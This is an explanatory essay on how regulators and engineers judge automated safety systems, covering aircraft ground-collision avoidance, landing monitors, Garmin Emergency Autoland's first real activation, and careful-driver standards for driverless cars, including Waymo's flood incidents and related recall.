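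LeClair and colleagues found no complete set of accepted methods for certifying automatic ground-collision avoidance on light aircraft, and proposed one assembled from the rules for autopilots, terrain warnings, traffic-collision systems and databases. They suggest that false activations that create a new danger of collision should occur no more than once in 10,000 flight hours near airports and once in 100,000 elsewhere. The second limit is close to the rate of all fatal accidents in American general aviation, which was 0.98 per 100,000 hours in 2019. These limits are reasonable only if pilots notice nearly all such activations and disconnect the system in time, so regulators could not simply apply them to an aircraft without a pilot.

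### Limiting the controller gradually

Recent research also explores monitors that restrict a controller by degrees instead of switching it off. A common tool is the control barrier function. In its simplest form, h is the height above a chosen minimum, α is a constant, and the rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The permitted rate of descent shrinks as the aircraft approaches the minimum height. The limit is the aircraft's height above that minimum multiplied by a constant, α. If α is 0.25 per second, the limit is 100 feet per second at 400 feet above the minimum and 10 feet per second at 40 feet. The software changes a command from the pilot or program only when the command would break this rule, and it makes the smallest change possible. An aircraft's controls affect its acceleration before its rate of descent, so designers use an extended version of the rule, called an exponential control barrier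 function, that also limits acceleration.

*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies this method to ground-collision avoidance. In simulation, the system avoided the ground in 99.88% of cases, with no nuisance activations, while staying within the aircraft's limits. Whether it would also avoid nuisance activations in real flight depends on how closely the simulated flights resemble real ones.

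Landing is a problem under the same rule. At its limit, the rule is identical to the basic flare law for automatic landing. Designers add a small constant rate of descent to that law to bring the wheels onto the runway, but a barrier set at the runway surface would forbid this addition because it permits no descent at zero height.

### A third of ordinary flights

Designers of ground-collision systems usually switch the protection off for landings. They can suppress it when the landing gear is down, assuming that the pilot intends to land, or when the aircraft is close to a known runway. LeClair and colleagues recommend aggressive suppression around airports, partly because a false activation is most dangerous there.

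*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) shows how difficult this is to get right. A version of NASA's module tuned for light aircraft prevented a collision in 98.45% of over 60,000 simulated emergencies. Many of the failures were at very low speed in steep mountains, where a light aircraft has little ability to climb.

To measure nuisance activations, they took position reports from more than 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in California, used a model to fill in missing values such as bank angle, and checked whether the module would have intervened. It would have intervened unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of the flights, mostly near airports. Typical triggers included practice circuits, landings followed by an immediate take-off, and training for emergency landings. Errors in the position data caused some activations,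 so the true rate may be lower.

The flights totalled just over 3,000 hours, so there was almost one affected flight for every hour flown. The loosest nuisance limit that LeClair and colleagues propose is one activation in ten hours, for continuous low flying in mountains. An earlier version of the system caused few nuisances in their own trial, but that trial lasted only 61 hours.

Hook and colleagues conclude that the module needs further tuning. Better suppression would reduce the nuisance, but the aircraft has no protection wherever the system is off. A learned controller that lands the aircraft would perform most of its task there.

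### When a go-around is no longer safe

A monitor for landings could use a different limit. It could check whether the aircraft was on course to touch down in the right place, at an acceptable rate of descent and pointing along the runway. The recovery would be a go-around, the action that crews' own rules already prescribe for an unstable approach. But a go-around begins with the aircraft still descending, so it uses up height before it gains any:

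height lost = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the rate of descent, t is the delay before the aircraft responds and a is the upward acceleration. The following figures are illustrative. The first column uses the descent rate from the earlier landing example, 12 feet per second. The second is for a headwind that has just dropped, so the aircraft is sinking faster and its wings have less lift to spare.

| | Steady air | Sudden loss of headwind |
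|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent | 12 ft per second | 20 ft per second |
| Upward acceleration | 0.15 g | 0.10 g |
| Height lost in a 1-second delay | 12 ft | 20 ft |
| Height lost while levelling off | 15 ft | 62 ft |
| Total | 27 ft | 82 ft |

In steady air, the monitor could wait until about 27 feet, roughly where a pilot begins the flare. If a go-around started at 15 feet without a flare, the wheels would hit the runway at almost 11 feet per second, slightly faster than the landing gear is designed for. Touching the runway gently is not necessarily a failure, but contact is much more dangerous if the aircraft is banked or pointing the wrong way.

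The gust triples the height needed. To guarantee a safe go-around in either case, the monitor would have to make its final decision at 82 feet, about five seconds before the flare. At Hamburg in 2008 the aircraft started to drift at 75 feet, so the monitor would probably have detected no problem by then. It could go on checking below 82 feet, but a go-around would no longer be guaranteed safe. The monitor would have to compare the danger of a late go-around with the danger of landing, and both depend on what the wind does next.

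A 5 g pull-up is strong enough that a gust makes little difference. LeClair and colleagues note that certified civil autopilots generally command less than 2 g, and an airliner on approach can pull even less than that. The monitor therefore has to predict the wind as well as the aircraft's path, and a cautious prediction would trigger go-arounds on many approaches that would have ended in good landings.

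Rules also limit how low an autopilot may take over. One common autopilot for the Piper Cherokee, a light aircraft, must be off below 200 feet on an approach. American airline rules restrict how low a crew may engage the autopilot during a go-around, but set no minimum height if it was already flying when the go-around began. A monitor would therefore be easier to add to an automatic landing than to a manual one.

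The nuisance criterion is harder to apply to airline landings. Almost any alert fighter pilot will pull up before hitting a mountain, so engineers could find a time by which all of them would have acted. Airline pilots have no such shared limit for abandoning a landing. If testers asked them whether an automatic go-around had come too soon, their answers would conflict, and some of the pilots who objected might be wrong.

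A monitor could still guard against a learned landing controller's errors during most of the approach. For the last part, when the aircraft is too low for a go-around to be certain to succeed, certifiers would need evidence about the controller itself, including how it behaves in gusts.

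## A system that lands when the pilot cannot

The F-16's ground-collision system returns control within seconds, on the assumption that the pilot will soon be able to fly again. If the only pilot of a small aircraft has a heart attack, there may be nobody on board who can take control. Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, designed Emergency Autoland for that situation. It picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway without crew supervision or an instrument landing system.

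The FAA first certified Garmin Autoland in 2020, for the Piper M600, a single-engined turboprop (*Garmin Autoland certified for general aviation aircraft*, General Aviation News, 2020). By mid-2024 more than 800 new aircraft had it, according to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the British Civil Aviation Authority. The Authority describes the system as an attempt to save an aircraft that "might otherwise be lost". That standard is much easier to meet than the one for an airliner's automatic landing, which must be at least as safe as a landing by the crew.

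### From activation to touchdown

Anyone on board can start the system by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot has done nothing for a long time, if the autopilot has had to level the aircraft after unstable flight, or if the cabin loses pressure. After a pressure loss, the autopilot first makes an emergency descent, by default to 15,000 feet. The system waits up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button, or two minutes after an automatic start, so that a pilot can cancel a false alarm. The pilot can also cancel at any later time by disconnecting the autopilot.

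Inactivity is an imperfect sign of incapacity, because a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods while the autopilot flies. In Garmin's patent, *Emergency autoland system* (2020), Haskins, Duerksen and colleagues describe a message asking whether the pilot is awake, followed by sounds or vibration if nobody dismisses it. The patent sets out possible designs, so the certified system may differ in detail.

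Once active, the system sends an emergency code and a mayday call, flies straight and level for 25 seconds, then turns towards its chosen airport. Screens in the cockpit show passengers the route and the time to landing, and explain how a passenger in a front seat can talk to controllers, according to *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA by Franklin (2021). Passengers have to keep their hands and feet off the controls, which move by themselves. Near the airport, the system broadcasts its position, runway and landing time every 90 seconds.

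The final approach follows satellite guidance. According to the magazine Twin & Turbine (2019), Garmin first tried satellite positions alone for the flare, but the results varied with the quality of the signal, so engineers added a radio altimeter. They practised the flare at "virtual airports" in mid-air, where a mistake would not damage the aircraft, and tried it in different crosswinds. After a real landing, the system brakes to a stop, shuts down the engine on most types and announces that the aircraft is blocking the runway.

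### Scoring the runways

The system searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within range of the remaining fuel if that is less. In the design that Haskins and colleagues describe, it rejects airports without a hard runway or a suitable satellite approach. It then gives each remaining runway a merit, M, between −1 and 1 for each of several attributes, such as length, weather and travel time. A negative merit means that the attribute is outside its limit. Each attribute also has a weight, K, and the score is:

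total merit = Σ(K × M), minus ΣK if any M is negative

The following weights and merits are invented to show how the penalty works.

| Attribute | Weight | Nearby airport | Distant airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Runway | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Travel time | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Control tower | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Total after penalty | | −6.8 | 3.1 |

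Without the penalty, the system would choose the nearby airport despite its gusts. The penalty ensures that a runway that breaks any limit never outscores one that breaks none. No merit exceeds 1, so the weighted sum is at most ΣK, and subtracting ΣK leaves zero or less. But the score changes abruptly at the limit. If the gusts eased just enough to raise the weather merit from −0.1 to 0, the nearby airport's total would jump from −6.8 to 3.6 and the system would choose it.

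*A fuzzy based site selection framework for emergency landings of commercial aircraft* describes earlier methods of ranking airports, which scored runway length, approach quality and crosswind but mostly did not consider the flight there. Haskins and colleagues also lower a runway's score if the route to it passes within roughly 5 to 15 miles of a severe storm, and treat the runway as out of limits if the route passes within about 2 to 4 miles.

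If storms block every route, the system relaxes these tolerances until it finds a route. If no airport is within range, it picks the one it can reach soonest and ignores all other criteria. The crew of an airliner can wait or divert when the wind is above the autoland limit, but an aircraft with nobody to fly it has to land somewhere before the fuel runs out. The designers therefore made the system always choose a route and an airport, even if the choice is bad.

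A pilot would normally make the trade-offs between these attributes on the day. Twin & Turbine reports that each manufacturer decides how much each attribute counts for its own type of aircraft. For the M600, Piper chose 5,000 feet as the ideal minimum runway length and 4,500 feet as acceptable if there was no alternative. A manufacturer may also let a more capable aircraft fly through light rain that a smaller one would avoid.

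According to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, Garmin's engineers began by asking how pilots choose an airport. They then showed the system's choices to the company's test pilots and adjusted the weights until the pilots agreed with them. MYCIN's developers had used a similar process, and it suits this task well because most of what matters in choosing an airport is already in databases and weather reports. But a pilot who sees a sensible answer may accept it without considering the alternatives, so a stronger test would have been to have pilots choose first and then compare their choices with the system's.

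### What the designers left out

Garmin turned some parts of a pilot's judgement into rules or weights and left others out altogether.

| What a pilot would judge | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Which runway to use | Picks the highest score |
| How close to fly to a storm | Applies set distances, and relaxes them if there is no other route |
| Whether to change destination | Keeps checking the weather, but commits to landing at the final approach fix, the point where the last part of the approach begins |
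| How to avoid other aircraft | Cannot detect them, and does not respond to collision-avoidance commands |
| Whether to accept a controller's instruction | Cannot follow any |
| Whether the runway is clear | Lands even if something is blocking it |

Human pilots spend much of an approach dealing with other people. They may ask for a different runway, agree to slow down behind another aircraft, or go around because the one ahead has not cleared the runway in time. The system does none of this, and it may enter controlled airspace without permission and land on a runway other than the one in use, the Civil Aviation Authority warns. Some older versions of the software may select a closed runway.

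The system assumes that the runway and airspace are clear. Jackson and Zave call these domain assumptions, and people outside the aircraft have to make them true. The system therefore broadcasts its intentions, and the Authority wrote to controllers and airports as well as pilots. Controllers can usually clear the way for one aircraft in an emergency, but they could not do it for every arrival at a busy airport.

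### Wind, ice and water on the runway

Neither the Authority nor Franklin gives a maximum wind for Emergency Autoland. Garmin's patent uses wind mainly to score runways, with strong winds and gusts lowering the score. One reason for the lack of a limit may be that airliner crews use the wind limit in their manual to decide when not to use autoland, and here there may be no crew to make that decision. Engineers can still test the system in a stated wind, as Daher did with its TBM 940 turboprop. In Plane & Pilot's *Flying The Daher TBM 940*, Daher's chief test pilot describes hundreds of approaches to a virtual airport at 6,000 feet "in all wind configurations".

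On some aircraft types, the system can turn on the de-icing equipment, and on the M600 it does so whenever the outside air is below 5 °C. A pilot would look for ice on the wings, but the system relies on temperature, a cautious proxy that every aircraft can measure. The system on the M600 also flies the approach slightly faster than the manual recommends, in case there is ice or wind shear. A pilot would decide how much speed to add on each approach, but the system always adds some, so it needs more runway.

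The system handles slippery runways in a similar way. It cannot measure grip, so it lands firmly, "as if the runway were always slicked with a quarter-inch of rain", according to FLYING magazine. That is twice the depth of water on which the Airbus aquaplaned at Warsaw. The landing is harder than necessary on a dry runway, but nobody has to judge how wet the runway is. A firm touchdown does not guarantee that the aircraft will stop on ice.

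Franklin warns that the system also may not work if the aircraft has a mechanical fault, has run out of fuel, or has something obstructing its controls.

### Two conscious pilots in Colorado

On 20 December 2025 a King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, was climbing away from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. At 23,000 feet the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement that the pilots put on oxygen masks and the emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically (AIN, *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, 2025). The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the plane safely. The FAA confirmed the activation, and Garmin called it the first in an emergency (ABC News, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025).

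Throughout the approach, the system broadcast "pilot incapacitation", which was false. Some early news reports repeated it, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, which the site later corrected. The message relies on a simple assumption:

the system is active ⟹ the pilot cannot fly

The system had detected a loss of cabin pressure, which can leave pilots unconscious, but both pilots had put on their masks in time. Another pilot heard one of them make a couple of calls through what sounded like a mask, then nothing. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away.

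The crew could have disconnected the system but chose to leave it on and monitor it. Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, explained that the crew were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. He also called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)". If a controller had asked them to turn, the crew would have had to disconnect the whole system to comply.

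This raised the question of whether a capable crew should use the system. Franklin had written in 2021 that pilots should not use it when they are fully able to land, and that it is not approved for normal flight. Townsley cited the captain's emergency authority under United States rules to depart from other rules as far as an emergency requires. The crew's decision to use the system seems reasonable, because lack of oxygen can impair pilots before they notice it, and these two were ready to take over if the system went wrong.

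The flight provides little evidence about landing in bad weather. The tower reported a wind from 350 degrees at 6 knots, and the aircraft landed on runway 30 Right, which points roughly towards 300 degrees. The crosswind was therefore 6 × sin 50°, or less than 5 knots. The flight also did not test the emergency Garmin designed the system for, because both pilots could still fly.

### Better than a crash

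The case for approving Emergency Autoland depends on what would happen without it. If nobody on board can fly, the aircraft will almost certainly crash, although a passenger occasionally manages to land with a controller's help. A system that failed one landing in five would still save most of the people who needed it.

A modest amount of testing is enough to support that claim. AOPA's *HomeSafe certified for TBM 940* reports that Daher's programme included 200 automatic landings. Even if all of them succeeded, the 3/N formula would show only that the failure rate was below about 1.5%, which is far short of the airliner criteria. But a system with a 1.5% failure rate would still land 98 or 99 of every 100 aircraft that lost their only pilot.

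The comparison also makes the lack of a reliable gust model much less of an obstacle to approval. If no one on board can land the aircraft, the system would be worth using even if it failed in 30% of landings in gusts. Engineers can therefore approve it without first working out how an expert handles a gust at 20 feet.

This argument is less clear for people outside the aircraft, because the system may steer it towards an occupied runway. An uncontrolled aircraft also endangers them, but it is not usually heading for one. The system's broadcasts reduce the runway danger only if other pilots and controllers hear them and act in time.

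The argument fails if the system takes over from a healthy pilot who could have landed normally. The designers rely on the delay and the disconnect button to prevent that. The risk may grow as more people can start the system. The Epic E1000 AX, a single-engined turboprop, has buttons throughout the cabin, so a nervous passenger could press one while the pilot was busy but well. Ryan reported in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (2026) that the FAA's approval of the system for that aircraft was announced on 30 September 2026. Earlier that month, Pilatus announced that the FAA and EASA had approved it for the PC-12 PRO, according to Ryan's *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (2026). Pilatus had been delivering those aircraft since 2025 with the system installed but not yet certified.

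The Colorado crew was between the two cases. Without the system, they would have had to land by hand in oxygen masks after an unexplained failure, which is harder than a normal landing but far from certain to end in a crash. Two alert pilots watching the system may well be safer than the pilots or the system alone, since they could disconnect it if they saw a vehicle on the runway, but one successful landing cannot show how much safer.

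If an operator used the system for every flight, the alternative would always be a competent pilot. At a 1.5% failure rate, an aircraft that made 1,000 landings a year would have 15 failed landings. The operator would need evidence that failures were thousands of times rarer, and would again face the full problem of modelling severe gusts.

### Certifying an automated pilot for routine flight

Merlin, an American company, is trying to meet that harder standard. It is developing an automated pilot to fly ordinary flights from take-off to touchdown, under the certification rules for small aircraft. Because these flights are not emergencies, the system has to do jobs that Garmin could leave out. It has to follow controllers' instructions, fit in with other traffic and abandon a landing when the runway is not clear.

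Merlin's design includes a learned component that interprets controllers' spoken instructions. It converts an instruction to change heading, height or speed into a command for the computer that flies the aircraft. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority is leading the certification, and the FAA is taking part so that it can consider approving the system in the United States.

In August 2026 Merlin announced that the communication system and the flight-control computer had passed the third stage of the software review, according to Ryan's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (2026). At this stage, reviewers check whether the company has tested its software against requirements set earlier. This verification does not establish whether the requirements are right for a gusting crosswind.

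Merlin also says it has agreed with the New Zealand regulator on what evidence it must provide for the learned component. It still has to produce that evidence and satisfy the regulator, and the complete system does not yet have final certification.

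## Driving carefully in rain and fog

Regulators can judge an automatic landing by where and how hard the wheels touch down. Most of a car journey has no such measure. Road law mainly requires people to drive as a reasonable person would, and examiners, police and courts decide what that means in each case. The maker of a driverless car has to decide this in advance, for every road and kind of weather in which the car will drive.

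### Overtaking without cutting in

Rule 163, in the *Using the road (159 to 203)* section of the Highway Code, the official guide for British road users, covers overtaking and includes some numerical limits. Drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and should pass a horse at under 10 mph with at least 2 metres of space. They should leave more space at higher speeds and in bad weather, but the rule gives no figure for how much. It also contains the advice mentioned earlier, to move back to the left as soon as possible but not to "cut in". Learners come to judge how close is too close without being given the specific distance that a programmer needs.

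The rule also recommends extra care at night, because people find it harder to judge speed and distance in the dark. Radar measures distance equally well day or night. Designers therefore have to work out why each piece of advice exists before they can decide how it should apply to a machine.

Some rules depend on what other people do. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the advice not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. A car can follow this advice only by assuming how fast the other driver will approach, and the assumption may be wrong.

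Researchers who translate traffic rules into logic have to define terms that the rules leave undefined. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that formalised German rules on overtaking, including one that no following road user may be "endangered" by a lane change. The researchers had to define "endangered" before a theorem-proving program could check anything.

The Highway Code's *Introduction* explains that the words "MUST" and "MUST NOT" mark legal requirements. Rule 163 mostly uses "should", so breaking it is not in itself an offence, although a court may take the breach into account. Even so, the British government has proposed testing driverless cars against the whole Code, including the advice.

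### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Most drivers could recognise such a driver from the passenger seat but would find it harder to define one.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft principles, reports that an earlier request for evidence produced no clear definition. Respondents listed behaviours instead, such as anticipating hazards and adjusting to the weather. The department grouped these into five themes and wrote ten principles. Under Principle 4, vehicles should adapt to road and weather conditions and "maintain safe margins", but the principle does not specify the margins.

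Some respondents wanted a number instead, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions. The department rejected this partly because it would need too much data. About five people die on British roads for every billion miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as average, according to the 3/N formula used earlier for automatic landings. By May 2026 Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had published safety data covering 170 million miles. The department also points out that collision figures arrive too late to help an official decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

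Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. The department cites Waymo's peer-reviewed finding that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This is good evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about storms, which make up a small share of those miles. An operator that suspends its service in the worst weather also removes the hardest driving from its record. Principle 10 partly addresses this by requiring comparisons with human drivers to use data from similar places and circumstances.

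Another way to apply the standard is to have an examiner assess the car. The British agencies that test drivers and approve vehicles have adapted the framework used for driving examiners to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for systems that keep a car in its lane. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition makes the standard more specific but doesn't describe the skill. An examiner can judge only what happens during the test, which may not include a flooded road or dense fog.

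### A formula for a safe gap

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a mathematical version of reasonable care. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. As Sogokon and colleagues summarise it, RSS has five rules:

- Keep far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle in front.
- Leave other vehicles enough room when moving in front of them.
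- Do not insist on having priority if another driver fails to give way.
- Take extra care where something blocks the view.
- Prevent any accident that can be prevented without causing a different one.

For the first rule, RSS calculates how far behind another car it is safe to drive. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, before it brakes at a rate it can be relied on to achieve. The gap must be long enough for the rear car to stop without touching the front one:

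d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car accelerates at a or less during its response time ρ, then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at c or less. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and c is 8 m/s². The rear car travels 12.9 metres while responding and 87.8 metres while braking. The front car travels 39.1 metres before it stops. The safe gap is 12.9 + 87.8 − 39.1, or about 62 metres.

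| Braking by the rear car (b) | Braking by the front car (c) | Safe gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 62 m | 2.5 |
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 91 m | 3.6 |
| 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 78 m | 3.1 |

The same formula can define cutting in, because a car that has just overtaken becomes the front car. Suppose the overtaking car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the other car at 20. With the braking rates in the first row, the overtaking car must be 29 metres ahead before moving back, which takes about 6 seconds after it has drawn clear. With those in the second row, it needs 48 metres and almost 10 seconds. On a two-lane road, it spends that time facing oncoming traffic. The two halves of Rule 163 therefore conflict, more so on a wet road. The formula can quantify this conflict, but somebody still has to decide how to balance the danger of cutting in against that of oncoming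 traffic.

### Grip that the car cannot see

A computer can calculate the formula exactly, and a car's sensors can measure both speeds and the gap, but the braking rates are assumptions that depend on tyre grip. As with an aircraft on a wet runway, there is little direct evidence of a car's grip until it brakes hard. Designers can use proxies, such as the air temperature, a rain sensor or the road's appearance, but a wet road and one covered in clear ice can look much the same.

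The grip available to the front car is even harder to estimate, because the car behind cannot inspect the front car's tyres. The second and third rows of the table differ only in how hard the front car is assumed to brake, and this changes the gap by 13 metres.

If neither car can brake at more than 1 m/s² on ice, the formula gives a safe gap of only 51 metres at 25 metres per second, which is shorter than the 62 metres in the first row. The front car would take so long to stop that the rear car would need little extra room. But if the front car had winter tyres and could brake at 3 m/s², the safe gap would be 260 metres. If the front car hit a stationary lorry, it would stop far more quickly than braking could stop it. Rule 126 of the Highway Code advises drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds on a dry road, twice as much on a wet one and up to ten times as much on ice, or up to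 500 metres at this speed. The advice is crude, but it does not assume that the car in front will slide too.

Fog adds a limit on speed. A careful driver should be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Using the same response time and ignoring any acceleration, the condition is:

vρ + v²/2b ≤ s

where s is the distance the driver can see. If s is 50 metres and the car can brake at 4 m/s², its speed should be no more than about 18 metres per second, or 40 mph. If snow limits braking to 2 m/s², the maximum falls to about 29 mph. But the value of s depends on what the car has to see. Its sensors may detect a lorry through the fog at 50 metres and miss a pedestrian until 25.

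If a designer chooses the worst plausible value for everything, the car will leave a very long gap, and other drivers may pull into it, forcing the car to drop back again. One respondent to the Department for Transport's request for evidence suggested that overcautious automated cars could make human drivers more aggressive. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for safety models of this kind, lists the assumptions that designers should consider but does not set their values.

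RSS therefore turns "reasonable care" into a specification that engineers can verify, but much of the judgement remains in its domain assumptions. The specification is still useful because an engineer and a regulator can argue more productively about whether 3 m/s² is right for heavy rain than about the word "reasonable".

### Avoiding blame and avoiding crashes

Sogokon and colleagues report a criticism that RSS aims to keep an automated car from causing an accident, when it should aim to avoid accidents altogether. A car could meet the basic rule for following distance and still have a crash that a good driver would have avoided.

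For example, suppose another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 25 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². An automated car travelling at the same speed responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², the rate the car-following rule requires. It hits the other car at a relative speed of about 13 m/s, or 29 mph. The driver who cut in is to blame, but the automated car would have stopped more than 7 metres short if it had braked at 8 m/s².

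Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection in their original proposal. They argued that software can guarantee only how its own car behaves, not that the car will never be in an accident, because a car hemmed in by traffic on a motorway cannot escape if another car swerves into it. Their fifth rule also requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing, if it can do so safely. In the example, this means braking harder than 4 m/s².

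The reply is convincing for a dry, empty road, but in rain the fifth rule depends on the same uncertain assumptions as the first. Braking at 8 m/s² may be impossible, and swerving may put the car into a skid or into the path of a vehicle hidden by spray. The system has to judge whether it can avoid one accident without causing another, and the formula for following distance does not cover this judgement.

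### A model of a competent driver

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses a mathematical model of a competent and careful driver to decide which crashes such a system should prevent. If the modelled driver would avoid a crash in a given situation, the system has to avoid it too. The regulation applies on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h.

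When another car cuts in, the modelled driver notices it once it has moved 0.375 metres sideways. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to a maximum of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose a car travelling 10 metres per second slower starts to pull in ahead. The modelled driver closes the gap by 11.5 metres before braking begins and by about 9.5 metres more before the speeds match, so the driver needs a gap of 21 metres. If the gap is 25 metres, the modelled driver can avoid a crash, so the system must avoid it too. But the model's maximum braking rate is for a dry road. If rain limited braking to 4 m/s², the modelled driver would need 27 metres and would hit the other car. A regulator who adjusted only the model's braking rate for wet roads would therefore excuse the system from preventing that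 crash.

Careful human drivers slow down in the rain before anything goes wrong. This model begins when the hazard appears, so it mainly tests reaction time, where a computer already has an advantage. It leaves out most of the anticipation that people told the Department for Transport they associate with careful driving. An amendment to the regulation improved on this by adding a second model that also brakes gently before a situation becomes critical. Neither model covers whether to drive through water.

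### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the United States road-safety regulator, states that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The sensors had therefore detected the danger, and the fault lay in the software's response. Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, but the surface of the water does not show how deep it is, so a driver decides whether to go further by looking at the kerb, at parked cars and at how other vehicles are coping.

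All 3,791 cars covered by the recall had the defect because they shared the same driving system. A mistake in shared software can affect a whole fleet in the same storm, whereas one person's misjudgement of a flood affects one car.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall. Waymo had limited the conditions in which its cars would drive, much as aircraft manufacturers set a wind limit for automatic landing. It did this before it had changed how the cars responded to deep water.

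The cars could also be too cautious. In early May a Waymo stopped at water on a road in Austin while human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty, according to Traffic Technology Today. A lower threshold for stopping would keep some cars out of deep water but strand others in front of shallow water. Stopping on a 40 mph road is also risky, because a driver behind may not expect it.

### Storms in Atlanta and San Francisco

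Within weeks, a sudden storm tested the new restrictions by flooding streets in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding had started before the National Weather Service sent a flash-flood advisory, and that these alerts were only one of its inputs. Even so, the storm showed the weakness of using the weather as a proxy for water on the road. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from another cause, such as a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer.

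*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (AJC, 2026) describes a ride in which a Waymo carrying Rachael Knudsen, a member of the newspaper's staff, got stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over for safety but chose a flooded church car park, and a Waymo employee had to reverse it out remotely. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it got stuck in the right-hand lane, although traffic was moving more easily through shallower water on the left. Knudsen easily explained what the car should have noticed. It needed a rule for judging water depth from other vehicles, and a passenger could have suggested one.

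Operating conditions are also harder to enforce on a road than in the air. An airliner can usually divert to an airport with better weather, but a car that meets a flash flood is already outside its operating conditions and still has to find somewhere safe to pull over.

On 18 November a storm brought 59 millimetres of rain to central San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it did not suspend service until after 11 a.m. At least five cars stopped in flooded streets, according to the city's mayor. Stopping kept them from being swept away, but some blocked traffic. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that staff took half an hour to remotely move one of the cars to the side of the road.

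Before the next storms, Waymo suspended its service from 4 a.m. on 23 November. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," it said in a statement quoted in L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The decision was reasonable after what had happened five days earlier, but it meant that people rather than the cars judged whether the weather was fit for driving. They used a forecast for the whole area, so passengers lost the service even on streets that stayed dry.

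California's vehicle regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 17 November because of incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, not floods. Waymo launched in Denver in September and was still testing its cars in snow there in late November.

### The British and UN rules in 2026

Britain's ten safety principles were still a draft in June 2026, when the Department for Transport opened its consultation. The draft sets the safety standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would also allow a higher one. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard and that setting one could delay the benefits of the technology. When an earlier government proposed the same level, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, published in June 2025, the UK government said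 it planned to have the detailed legislation ready by the second half of 2027.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was also still a proposal in June 2026. The department expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The draft requires the systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", which it describes as a general concept. Manufacturers would have to support their claims with a structured safety case, show that their test methods were sound, and monitor their vehicles in service.

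An official assessing a car like the one in San Antonio under the British draft would apply two principles. Principle 4 requires the car to adjust to the weather, which it did by slowing down, but that was inadequate. Principle 9 requires it to recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it may exceed them, and the car had no adequate strategy for deep water. Neither principle specifies the depth at which a car should stop, or what it should do if the only place to stop is also under water. The manufacturer would have to propose answers, and the official would have to judge whether a careful driver would agree.
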